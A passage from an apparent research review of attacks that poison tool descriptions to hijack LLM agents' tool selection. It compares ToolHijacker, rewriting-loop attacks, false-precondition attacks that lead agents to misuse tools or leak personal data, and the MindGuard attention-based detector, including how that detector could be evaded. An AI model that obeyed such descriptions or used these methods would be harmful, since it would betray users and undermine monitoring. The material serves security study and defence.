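| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 92.2% | 88.2% | 83.9% |

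An earlier version of the paper, with seven tasks per collection, gave almost the same result for GPT-4o on MetaTool (96.43% for the gradient-free version). The rates are high throughout, including on commercial models from two companies. They are less precise than they would be with 1,000 independent tests per collection, because the 1,000 queries share only ten malicious descriptions for each version of the attack. Shi and colleagues also report that perplexity filters missed most of the descriptions, and that two models trained to resist injected commands usually chose the attacker's tool anyway.

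The retriever shortlisted five tools from ToolBench's 9,650, and a single malicious tool was among them for 96.1% of queries in the gradient-free version of the attack and 97.8% in the gradient-based one. Shi and colleagues think simpler attacks did badly because they often failed at this step. When a tool's description was only an order to choose it, GPT-4o chose it for just 6.0% of MetaTool queries. Such an order has little in common with a question about, say, space pictures, so the retriever rarely shortlisted the tool.

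### Each part of the description alone

Shi and colleagues tested what each part contributed by removing one at a time, on a single task with GPT-4o as the target. When the gradient-free description had both parts, GPT-4o chose the tool for 99% of queries. With only the retrieval part, the tool still appeared on every shortlist, but GPT-4o chose it 5% of the time.

The 5% result shows that, on this task at least, the attack's success did not come from better documentation. The gradient-free retrieval part is a clear summary of what the tool does, fitted to the kind of query users will send. It is close to the honest rewrite that a careful study needs as a control. Each MetaTool task has four or five suitable tools, so an even split would give each tool roughly 20% of the choices, but the well-described tool got only 5%.

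With only the selection part of its description, the gradient-free tool reached the shortlist for 65% of queries, and GPT-4o picked it for 63%, nearly every time it appeared. With only its selection part, the gradient-based tool reached the shortlist for 99% of queries, but GPT-4o picked it for only 16%, compared with 95% for the full description. The program had chosen the selection part's tokens with the retrieval part in front of them, and their effect seems to have depended on that text.

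The gradient-based version was also more fragile in two other ways. When the attacker optimised on one invented query, it succeeded on 32% of real queries, and it needed seven invented queries to reach 98%. The gradient-free version succeeded on at least 92% with a single invented query. When the attacker's practice shortlists contained only two tools, the gradient-based version's success rate fell by 50 percentage points as the real shortlist grew from one tool to five, while the gradient-free version's fell by 16.

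In both versions of ToolHijacker, the selection part begins with a sentence that instructs the model to choose the attacker's tool. Shi and colleagues maintain that the finished descriptions contain no jarring or obvious instructions. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) disagree in *Spoofing the Toolbox*. They generated their own descriptions with the gradient-free version, and their example contains an explicit instruction to pick the tool. If that example is typical, gradient-free ToolHijacker is closer to ordinary tool poisoning than to the advanced form, because it gives the model a command and uses the search to find an effective way to phrase it.

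### Results on newer models

The eight models that Shi and colleagues targeted all date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since worked hard to make models ignore commands in outside text. The high success rates may not hold for current models.

Dai and colleagues provided a partial check in October 2026. They compared their own attack with the gradient-free version of ToolHijacker, again using Llama 3.3 70B as the substitute, and offered each model ten tools without a retrieval step. The tools came from MetaTool and from a new collection based on real MCP servers. On the substitute, ToolHijacker succeeded on 83.0% of MetaTool queries and 75.2% of those in the new collection. The rates were 88.7% and 80.9% on GPT-5, and 62.4% and 71.6% on Qwen3.8 27B, an open model from August 2026. They were lowest on Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, at 58.2% and 42.6%.

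The attack still works on newer models, though usually less well than in the original tests. Dai and colleagues say that ToolHijacker's descriptions overfit to the substitute model. That could explain the result for Qwen2.5 Coder but not the one for GPT-5, on which ToolHijacker did better than on the substitute model. Models may just differ in how readily they follow instructions in a description.

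Dai and colleagues tested another attack that provides a baseline for these percentages. It copies the honest tool's description and wraps it in a tag marking it as important. Across the same four unfamiliar models and two collections, the models chose the copy for 47.6% of queries, about what one of two identical tools would get by chance. ToolHijacker averaged 67.7%. Its advantage was therefore about 20 percentage points, which is substantial but much smaller than a success rate of 80 or 90% suggests.

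Dai and colleagues left GCG out of their comparison because it needs the model's weights and produces unnatural text that people and filters easily notice. Their results therefore don't show how well gradient-optimised descriptions work against newer models. Belkhiter and colleagues tested newer open models but no commercial ones, and the newest commercial models that Shi and colleagues tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

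### Why one attack transfers and the other barely does

Gradient-based ToolHijacker and the function hijacking attack both swap tokens to lower a loss. On models they had not been optimised on, ToolHijacker succeeded on 74 to 100% of queries, while the function hijacking strings succeeded on 11 to 28%. The most likely reason for the gap is that ToolHijacker's text remains meaningful.

Shi and colleagues' own test of the loss suggests this. They removed one term at a time, again on a single task with GPT-4o as the target. The attack's success rate fell from 95% to 54% without L₁, and to 56% without L₂. It fell to 5% without L₃, the term that keeps the text readable, even though L₃ has the smallest weight of the three and is the only one that doesn't directly push the model towards the attacker's tool.

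They suggest that GPT-4o treats nonsensical text as suspicious. It is also possible that, without the readability term, the program could exploit peculiarities of Llama 3 8B that GPT-4o doesn't share. Testing the unreadable version on Llama 3 8B itself would distinguish between the two explanations. Belkhiter and colleagues' results favour the second, because their unreadable strings worked very well on the models they were made for and poorly on others.

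Other differences between the studies probably contribute, and no experiment has separated them:

- ToolHijacker has an easier goal. Its tool suits the user's request and only has to beat similar tools, whereas the function hijacking string has to make the model call an unsuitable one.
- Shi and colleagues asked every model for the tool's name in the same short format. Belkhiter and colleagues used each model's own format for tool calls and, for the Qwen models, an empty reasoning section. They blame these differences for the weak transfer, since a string that has learned to suppress Qwen's reasoning has wasted some of its effort when Mistral reads it.
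- The function hijacking search was longer, at 1,000 or 2,000 steps compared with 400. Zou and colleagues had already seen transfer decline when a search went on too long.

Shi and colleagues offer a more general explanation for their success, which is that developers train models on overlapping data and towards similar goals, so the models respond alike. This makes sense for meaningful text, because any capable model will understand a sentence that recommends a tool, and most have learned to follow instructions. It makes less sense for a jumble of fragments, whose effect depends on the exact weights of one model.

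Even when adversarial text is readable, its success can depend on the model used to produce it. When Shi and colleagues switched the substitute model in the gradient-based version from Llama 3 8B to the older Llama 2 7B, average success on one task fell from 96.5% to 81.4%, and success on Llama 3 70B fell from 100% to 34%. In the gradient-free version, the choice among eight substitutes made little difference, and average success ranged from 94.8% to 99.5%.

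Adversa AI's claim that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to one model is therefore true of some adversarial text but not all. An attacker with the weights of a small open model can use such weaknesses to force a call to the wrong tool, but the resulting string looks like nonsense and probably won't work if the agent runs on a different model. ToolHijacker largely avoids both problems, but it does so with language that also works on other models, not with a weakness specific to one, and it only gets the attacker's tool chosen over others that also suit the request. Neither study produced what Adversa AI's entry describes, a tool description that looks harmless to a reader but makes the model call the wrong tool.

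## Experiments in which another model rewrites the description

An attacker without gradients can still search for wording that makes an agent pick their tool. They ask a language model to write a tool description, count how often an agent picks the tool, and ask for a better version. Because a language model writes every version, the description reads as ordinary prose and lacks the jumbled fragments that make gradient-optimised strings conspicuous. The gradient-free version of ToolHijacker uses this method, and at least five other groups have built similar attacks. Some of their success rates exceed 90%, but in most of these tests the attacker's tool could do what the user had asked.

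### The rewriting loop

Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, describe the simplest version. They took ten everyday tasks, such as forecasting the weather and checking email addresses, and found five real tools for each that do the same job. The attack on one of those tools runs as follows:

1. A test agent receives 100 user requests and the five tools in random order. A program counts how often the agent picks the attacker's tool.
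2. A second language model reads the competing tools, a few of the requests, and every earlier version of the attacker's tool with its score. It then proposes a new name and description.
3. After ten rounds, the attacker keeps the version with the highest score.

The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but does need usage figures, which Sneh and colleagues assume a tool marketplace would supply. On DeepSeek's chat model, the loop raised the selection rate to about 82%. The rate still reached about 60% when the attacking model saw only the usage figures, without requests or competing tools. On most models, the first rewrite brought the largest gain. The attacking model sometimes tried shortcuts. For example, after failing to raise its tool's score, Gemini proposed the exact name of a more popular competitor, which the program rejected because two tools can't share a name.

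Other groups changed what the score rewards. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, give credit for progress. If the agent picks a version at rate p, and picked the version it grew out of at rate p₀, the program ranks the new version by

V = p + λ(p − p₀)

where λ is a number the attacker sets. With λ = 0.5, a version that rose from 0.40 to 0.60 scores 0.70, while one that rose from 0.64 to 0.65 scores 0.655. The first ranks higher, although the agent currently picks the second more often, because its last change helped more and further changes of that kind may help again.

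Dai and colleagues built an attack called TSA, which imitates one honest tool. Their program records whether the agent chose the imitation, the original, an unrelated tool or no tool, and responds differently to each. If the agent picks an unrelated tool, for example, the rewriting model blends the description with an earlier version that succeeded. The rewriting model also receives examples of successes and failures, and a perplexity score that steers it towards fluent prose. The search takes about four and a half minutes per task.

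Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, added a second judge. A version loses half the maximum score if another model considers it malicious.

In *MPMA* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4o rewrite the description in one of four advertising styles. In each of five further rounds, GPT-4o varies and combines the results and keeps the ten that look least suspicious. The researchers don't measure how often agents select the tool during these rounds, so any success is mostly due to the advertising style.

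*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-tested two of the attacks in this section on tasks that take several rounds of tool calls. Its own attack uses gradients on a small substitute model rather than having another model rewrite the description.

Sneh and colleagues report the highest score from all the rounds, which overstates the result somewhat. If wording had no effect and ten scores varied around 20% by chance alone, the highest would still average about 26%. A six-point difference hardly matters for a rate of 82%, but it does matter for the 34% that the attack reached on Llama 3.1.

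Most of the models in these studies are old by now.

| Study | Models that chose the tools | Release dates |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B | May 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Sneh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek Chat, gpt-oss 20B | July 2024 to August 2025 |
| Mo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B | July 2024 to April 2025 |
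| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three sizes of Qwen3 | March 2023 to mid-2025 |
| Dai and colleagues | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5, Qwen3.8 27B | November 2024 to August 2026 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with transfer tests on eight others up to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2024 to 2026 |

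### Praise

On many models, blunt praise works so well that an attacker hardly needs the rewriting loop. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied a provider of a paid server that wants more calls than its competitors. They used eight kinds of server, including weather, web search and cryptocurrency prices. For each kind, the agent received ten requests and could choose among six servers with the same function, one of them the attacker's, so an even split would give each server 16.67% of the requests. When the attacker's description began with a single sentence of extravagant praise, the agent chose that server for every request in almost all combinations of server kind and model.

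The advertising styles, which are meant to be less obvious, had mixed results. Averaged over the four styles, the attacker's server won 92% of requests on Gemini, 79% on DeepSeek-V3, 74% on Qwen3, 63% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22% on GPT-4o. Text presented as expert advice did best overall, winning at least 95% of requests on the first four models but only 22.5% on GPT-4o.

These averages rest on less evidence than they seem to. Of the 32 combinations of server and style on GPT-4o, 23 came out at exactly 0% or 100%. The ten requests for each server were probably so alike that the agent made the same decision ten times, so the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 80. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also calculated the 16.67% baseline rather than measuring it. If GPT-4o already favoured one of the six servers before anyone added advertising, the attacker's true starting rate could have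 been anywhere from 0% to 100%. When Dai and colleagues repeated part of the test, GPT-4o chose the attacker's time server for 90% of requests, compared with 0% in the original result they cite.

Sneh and colleagues measured their baseline and also tried adding a fixed boast to every description, without any search. It was a boast that the tool was superior and well maintained, with a famous endorsement and many users. The table shows how often agents picked the attacker's tool.

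| Model | No attack | After the rewriting loop | With the fixed boast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The boastful description outperformed the rewriting loop on five of the six models and averaged 65%, compared with 56% for the loop. The loop's main advantage is that its text loses less of its effect when a defender paraphrases every tool description.

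A tool's name also influences whether agents choose it. In a side experiment, Sneh and colleagues offered agents two tools that were identical except for the number at the end of their names. Qwen2.5 7B picked the tool numbered 1 in 73% of trials and Llama 3.2 3B in 66%, averaged over both orders of presentation. Sneh and colleagues suspect that the models take the number for a ranking.

They also tried each model's best descriptions on other models. The result depended mainly on which model read the description. DeepSeek picked the attacker's tool about 60% of the time regardless of which model had written the description, while Gemini and Llama mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Susceptibility to praise therefore seems to be a weakness that many models share to different degrees, whereas gradient searches exploit the peculiarities of a single model.

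### A close fit with the request

An agent can also choose a tool because its description matches what the user wants. In *Attractive Metadata Attack* (NeurIPS 2025), Mo and colleagues report success rates of 81 to 95% across ten scenarios and four models, but only when the attacker knows the agent's field, such as managing investment portfolios, and its other tools. They also tested attackers without this knowledge, and descriptions that a language model wrote on request without the search.

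| Model | Field known, with search | Field known, no search | Field unknown, with search | Field unknown, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 83.6% | 83.1% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 90.4% | 76.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.5% | 86.4% | 39.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 72.4% | 23.1% | 6.8% |

Knowing the field helped the attacker far more than the search did. On GPT-4o-mini, it added 58 percentage points, while the search added 9 when the attacker knew the field and 16 when they did not. Mo and colleagues did not include an honest rewrite as a control, so their results don't show how often the agents would have called a plainly described tool with the same function.

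Mo and colleagues' attacker wants personal data, not just traffic as a seller would. Each agent had a made-up user profile with 11 kinds of personal detail, which its system prompt marked as not for disclosure. The malicious tool listed such details among its parameters. Agents that called the tool nearly always filled them in, though they were somewhat more careful with credit card numbers. With the field known, the agents still completed between 86% and nearly 100% of the users' tasks, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. When Mo and colleagues connected the tools through MCP, the attack's success rates were 81 to 88% with the field known and 20 to 75% without.

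TSA imitates an existing tool. Dai and colleagues used Qwen3 8B to rewrite the descriptions and Llama 3.3 70B as the substitute model that chose among the tools. They tested TSA on MetaTool, on TSABench, their own collection of 144 tools from real MCP servers, and on MCP-Atlas, whose tasks need several tools each. Against the substitute model, TSA succeeded on about 88% of requests in the first two collections and 80.1% in MCP-Atlas. Its best result was 92.13%, against GPT-5 on TSABench.

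Dai and colleagues ran the earlier attacks under the same conditions, which makes this the fairest comparison available. On the four models that the attacks had not been optimised against, the average success rates were:

| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| TSA | 81.9% |
| ToolHijacker, gradient-free | 67.7% |
| *Attractive Metadata Attack* | 64.7% |
| Copy of the honest description in a tag marking it as important | 47.6% |
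| Advertising style from *MPMA* | 39.3% |

The search clearly mattered in this setting. A simpler version of TSA, in which the rewriting model rephrased the description regardless of which tool the agent had chosen, succeeded 40% of the time on the substitute model, compared with 88.65% for the full method. This version is roughly a control for honest rewriting, and it suggests that better documentation explains little of TSA's success. Agents likewise rarely chose ToolHijacker's tools when the descriptions lacked the part recommending the tool. A tool's fit to the task probably gets it considered, and other claims in its description then determine whether the agent chooses it. TSA's example still praises the tool for reliability and precision, though much more mildly than the fixed boast.

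### False preconditions

In the *MCP-ITP* attack, the poisoned tool's description claims that the agent must call another tool before it can do what the user asked. That other tool is legitimate but powerful, and the agent ends up misusing it. For example, a user might ask for the contents of a file, and the agent would overwrite a login key. The attack doesn't try to make the poisoned tool popular, and if it goes to plan, the agent never calls that tool.

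Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the honest server's tools but not the users' requests or the model's weights. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the descriptions, and Qwen3 32B was the test agent during the search, which ran for only about three rounds with five candidates each. The baseline was human-written descriptions for the same 548 cases in the MCPTox benchmark. Li and colleagues ran each setting once and left invalid responses out of the percentages.

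| Model | Written by hand | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.2% | 84.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 45.1% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 9.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning on | 32.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning off | 8.0% | 16.5% |
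| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 20.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 4.3% | 7.4% |

The loop raised the attack's success rate most on GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in the test, and barely raised it on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its effect on Gemini was larger than the success rate suggests, because the share of cases in which Gemini ignored the poisoned text and used the right tool fell from 41% to 6%. Much of that drop came from more calls to other tools and more refusals, which don't count as successful attacks but still leave the user without an answer.

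Reasoning made every Qwen3 model more vulnerable, whereas in the function hijacking attack it was an obstacle that the adversarial string had to suppress. The difference is that a false precondition gives the model something to reason about. A model that plans its steps will notice that one step supposedly has to come first, while a model that answers immediately may just call the obvious tool.

Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack. Their figures only partly support this, since Qwen3 235B was harder to attack than Qwen3 32B whether reasoning was on or off. But the 32B model may look more vulnerable than it is because the search used it as the test agent.

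This is the closest any of these studies comes to readable text that makes a model call the wrong tool. It still does not match Adversa AI's description, because the text contains an instruction. The instruction is false and worded as company policy, but anyone who knew how the tools worked could recognise it.

Zhou and colleagues use a different kind of precondition, an apparent problem that the attacker presents the tool as solving. The attacker might present it as a way to repair corrupted text, for instance, and want the agent to call it whenever such text turns up, however late in the task. With a plain description of the tool, Qwen2.5 7B ignored the problem from the start of a 20-round task, and larger models noticed it early on but rarely later. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a few words about the problem at the start of the model's reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B called the tool about 90%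 of the time in every round.

Zhou and colleagues therefore used gradients to find strings that make the model write those words itself. They placed the string either in material that honest tools retrieve or in the tool's description. In the second version, the problem is a contradiction in the retrieved material. They tested both versions on seven multi-round tasks, with 52 runs in all.

| Model | Plain description | String in retrieved material | String in the description |
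|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 of 52 | 39 of 52 | 41 of 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 of 52 | 47 of 52 | 40 of 52 |

On Llama, the string in the description was barely more effective than the plain text. It also transferred less well to other models than the string in retrieved material, which remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An attacker therefore needs to control more than a tool definition to use the stronger version of the attack.

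Rewriting a tool's description can affect more than which tool an agent chooses. In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that short descriptions can also change the arguments an agent passes in a call.

### Similar tools and different tools

Most of the highest success rates come from experiments with near-identical tools, where a small increase in one tool's score has a large effect on the model's choice. If two tools have equal scores, the model picks each half of the time, and raising the second tool's score by 2.2 points gives it 90% of the choices. If the first tool suits the request much better and leads by 7 points, the second starts with 0.1% of the choices, and the same increase brings it to 0.8%. A study of the first case would report a powerful attack, and a study of the second would report almost no effect, although the wording raised the score by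 the same amount in both.

TSA's 92% on GPT-5 belongs to the first case. Dai and colleagues gave the agent an honest tool that suited the request, the attacker's imitation of it, and several tools for other jobs. Only two tools suited the request, so an even split would have given the imitation 50%. When they increased the number of suitable honest tools from one to three, the success rate on the substitute model fell from 88.65% to 75.88%. But an even split among four suitable tools would give the imitation only 25%, so TSA's lead over chance grew, which shows that its wording does more than break ties between two similar tools.

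There is much weaker evidence that these attacks work when the tools do different jobs. Belkhiter and colleagues found that preference manipulation had almost no effect with such tools, and Zhou and colleagues found something similar in their longer tasks. On Qwen2.5 7B, the method from *Attractive Metadata Attack* succeeded in 4 of 52 runs and the *MPMA* advertising method in 7. On Llama 3.1 8B, they succeeded in 20 and 9. Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to the length of the tasks, but the user's request also didn't call for the attacker's tool, so an attractive description could do little to get it selected.

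The main exception is Mo and colleagues' attack when the attacker didn't know the field, which reached 83% on Gemma 3 and 77% on Llama 3.3 even though the attacker had not written the tool for the task. These agents could call the attacker's tool and still finish the job with the proper ones, so they only had to judge it worth an extra call, not choose it over a better-suited tool.

### Promotion and attack

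Much of this research describes a process that honest companies also use. Sneh and colleagues compare their loop to A/B testing, in which a company tries several versions of a text and keeps the one that performs best. They compare its effect to search engine optimisation. A developer who follows Anthropic's advice to write detailed descriptions, and then checks which version gets the most correct calls, is running nearly the same loop.

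Sneh and colleagues nevertheless call the practice malicious because it takes business from equally good competitors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that it could cost honest providers of web search servers alone more than $200,000 a year. But harming competitors doesn't necessarily harm the user. If tool poisoning means making a model act against the user's interest, persuading an agent to pick one of five equally good weather tools is promotion. It becomes an attack if the tool costs more than the alternatives, gives worse answers or does something the user wouldn't accept.

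By that standard, *MCP-ITP* is plainly an attack, and so is a tool that collects personal data against the agent's instructions. Whether TSA is an attack depends on what the imitation does once the agent calls it. Dai and colleagues assume that it secretly does something harmful, but they tested only descriptions and built no malicious tools, so their success rates would be the same for a harmless copy.

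Truthfulness is another possible test. Vague praise is hard to call false, but the boast that Sneh and colleagues used includes an endorsement and a number of users, which someone could check. If these claims are untrue, the description is deceptive however good the tool is. A marketplace could reject factual claims that the provider can't support, without judging anyone's motives. This rule would stop the fixed boast but allow most of TSA's milder wording.

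If promotion works, honest sellers have a reason to use it too, and the advantage might then disappear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues offered agents eight versions of a time server, six of which used one of their manipulations. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose a plain description, and their stated reason was that it was the most straightforward tool. GPT-4o and Qwen3 always chose a manipulated one. Dai and colleagues ran a similar contest between one honest description and five attacks across many more tools, and the agent chose TSA's version 50.4% of the time. Models may avoid praise once it is widespread and obvious, but mild praise could still give a tool an advantage.

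## Measurements of attention inside the model

Success rates show which tool a model calls, but not why. Adversa AI lists the manipulation of attention as one way adversarial wording could work. This could mean that unusual attention to the attacker's text merely accompanies a successful attack, that it causes the wrong call, or that attackers can steer it through their choice of words. Researchers have shown that unusual attention accompanies ordinary tool poisoning, but most of the evidence about the other two possibilities comes from attacks on chatbots without tools.

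### How a model calculates attention

A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads. To process a token, a head compares a list of numbers for that token (its query, q) with a list for each token read so far (its key, k). This gives each of those tokens a score:

sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

Here q · kᵢ means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and d is the length of the lists. The head then turns the scores into attention weights, using the same rule that turns scores into probabilities for the next token:

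aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

where exp(s) is *e* raised to the power s.

If three tokens have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, and dividing each by the total gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If new wording raises the last score to 3, that token's weight rises to 0.67. The other two weights fall to 0.24 and 0.09, even though their scores haven't changed, because the weights always add up to 1. A tool description can therefore draw attention away from the user's request or from an honest tool without altering either.

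The head's output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where vᵢ is a third list of numbers for token i. For each token, a layer takes what the model has already computed, adds the outputs of all its heads and the output of a block that processes that token alone, and passes the total to the next layer (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*).

A large shift in one head's attention may therefore change nothing that the user sees. The attention weight multiplies the value vector v, which may contain little that affects the choice of tool. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and the others may push the output toward a different tool. Even if the shift does favour the poisoned tool, it changes the model's choice only if it is large enough to overcome the legitimate tool's lead.

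### MindGuard

The best evidence that unusual attention accompanies tool poisoning comes from MindGuard, a detector first described in August 2025. MindGuard checks a tool call after the model has written it and before the application runs it. A call should depend on the user's request and the called tool's own definition. If another tool's definition strongly influenced the call, something is probably wrong. In Invariant Labs' email demonstration, for example, the description of a tool for adding numbers determined where an email went.

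The check has four steps:

1. A program divides the context into the user's request, each tool definition and the results of any earlier calls. It also splits the new call into the part that names the tool and the part that contains the arguments.
2. It merges the attention weights from all layers, counting the middle layers most, and removes attention sinks. These are tokens that draw a lot of attention from everywhere, often without meaning much. The program takes the 80 tokens with the most attention and discards those whose attention is spread very evenly.
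3. For each tool definition, it squares the remaining weights between the definition and the call and adds them up. Squaring stops many tiny weights from looking like one strong influence. A hundred weights of 0.002 add up to 0.2, the same as a single weight of 0.2, but after squaring, the single weight counts 100 times as much.
4. It computes a ratio for every tool that the agent did *not* call, and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold:

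ratio = influence of the uncalled tool / (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool)

Suppose the request in the email example has an influence of 0.2, the email tool 0.3 and the adding tool 0.6. The adding tool's ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard flags the call and identifies the adding tool as the source.

The developers compared poisoned calls from the MCPTox benchmark with two sets of harmless calls. In the harder test, a poisoned tool was present but had not affected the harmless calls. In the easier test, which used data from the ToolACE dataset, no tool was poisoned. Average precision summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds.

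| Model | Poisoned calls | Average precision, harder test | Average precision, easier test | Correct tool identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 68 | 93.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 289 | 98.1% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning off | 64 | 87.1% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning on | 343 | 92.9% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4 | 676 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 95.5% |
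| Mistral 7B | 87 | 81.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 187 | 94.7% | 99.2% | 100% |

MindGuard's developers report headline figures of 94 to 99% average precision and 95 to 100% correct attribution, which match the easier test. That test is arguably the more realistic one, since most agents have no poisoned tools most of the time. The attribution figure covers only the attacks that MindGuard had already caught.

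Average precision also depends on how common attacks are in the test data. Random guessing would score about 62% on Phi-4 in the easier test, because 676 of the 1,096 calls were poisoned, but 12% on Qwen3 8B with reasoning off. Results at a fixed threshold are easier to interpret. On Qwen3 8B with reasoning off, a threshold of 0.9 caught 91.2% of the poisoned calls. It flagged 0.9% of the harmless calls in the harder test and none in the easier one.

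### What MindGuard leaves out

MindGuard computes no ratio for the tool that the agent called, so it can't identify that tool as the source of an attack. It therefore can't trace most of the attacks in the tool-selection experiments, which aim to get the attacker's tool called. A successful selection attack tends to make a call look safer, because the influence of the attacker's tool moves into the denominator of the ratio, where MindGuard counts it as legitimate. With the numbers above, an honest uncalled tool with an influence of 0.1 would have a ratio of 0.1 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.125, and the call would pass.

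This is hard to fix, because every good tool description is supposed to influence whether the agent picks that tool. MindGuard suits attacks in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool, such as those using false preconditions in *MCP-ITP*. But its developers tested it only on descriptions from MCPTox, not on wording found by optimisation.

MindGuard's developers didn't test an attacker who knows how it works. They argue that such an attacker would have to keep attention to the poisoned text negligible in every layer and still change the decision, which they consider very difficult. But the attacker only has to keep the ratio below MindGuard's threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an uncalled tool could have almost as much influence as the request and the called tool combined. The developers also formally guarantee that any call that passes the check satisfies their security policy, but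 the guarantee assumes that attention measures influence, which they admit is not strictly true.

Running MindGuard also requires access to the model's internals. For a closed commercial model, only the provider has that access, and the developers designed MindGuard with providers in mind. They report that the check takes less than a second. A practical obstacle is that some fast software for running models, such as vLLM, doesn't expose attention weights (Chen, 2026, *Looking Is Not Picking*).

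### Whether attention explains a decision

MindGuard's results can't show that attention caused the poisoned calls. Both might result from something else, such as how the model interpreted the malicious instruction. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that they could often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction, which makes it unclear whether the original weights were the reason for it.

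Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that one can't treat the weights as a separate part and swap them at will, because training produces them together with the rest of the model. They also argued that whether attention explains a decision depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a plausible account can be useful even if it isn't the only possible one. Both papers studied small text classifiers that worked quite differently from today's language models, so neither settles how to read attention in an agent. MindGuard's developers cite both and maintain that total attention across many heads and layers is more reliable than attention from any single head.

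Chen provides more direct evidence about tools, measuring how much attention three small models gave to each tool definition on 900 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The models had to choose among the available function names, and they chose wrongly on 198 tasks. In 80% of these failures, the correct tool's definition received the most attention, compared with 21% expected by chance.

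Attention partly predicted the outcome. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the correct tool's lead in attention over the other tools was larger in the success 89% of the time when Chen measured it after the model had written the call, and 79% of the time when measured before. A program that replaced uncertain choices with the most-attended candidate raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9%. But the same approach lowered accuracy by 27 points on multi-step airline bookings, so the link between attention and choice is far from constant.

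MindGuard treats strong attention to a tool that the agent didn't call as a sign of poisoning, but in Chen's data this pattern often came from an honest mistake. MindGuard might therefore flag some of those mistakes as attacks. The warning could still help the user, but it would wrongly identify the tool's author as an attacker.

### Changing attention to see what happens

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested how GCG's jailbreak suffixes work by changing the model's attention without changing the text. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, they took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply from attending to the suffix. They did this by setting the attention scores to minus infinity in every layer, which makes the attention weights zero.

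When the researchers blocked attention between the formatting tokens and the suffix, the attack failed almost every time. Blocking other routes, such as attention from the beginning of the reply to the suffix, stopped it only occasionally. The block on the formatting tokens usually stopped the attack even when the researchers began the reply with words of agreement, so the suffix does more than get the model to start by agreeing.

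Blocking every route from the suffix would have proved little, since attention is the only way for information to pass between tokens and blocking it all would have the same effect as deleting the suffix. A striking amount depended on one short stretch of text. Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse with 300 pairs of failed and successful jailbreaks. In each pair, they copied the attention outputs at the formatting tokens from the successful attempt into the failed one, and in most cases the failed jailbreak then succeeded.

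A gentler change also had a large effect. Reducing the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's message to a tenth of their size lowered the jailbreak success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. The models lost at most about two percentage points on two standard tests of quality. This is good evidence that attention causes these jailbreaks to work, at least on small models.

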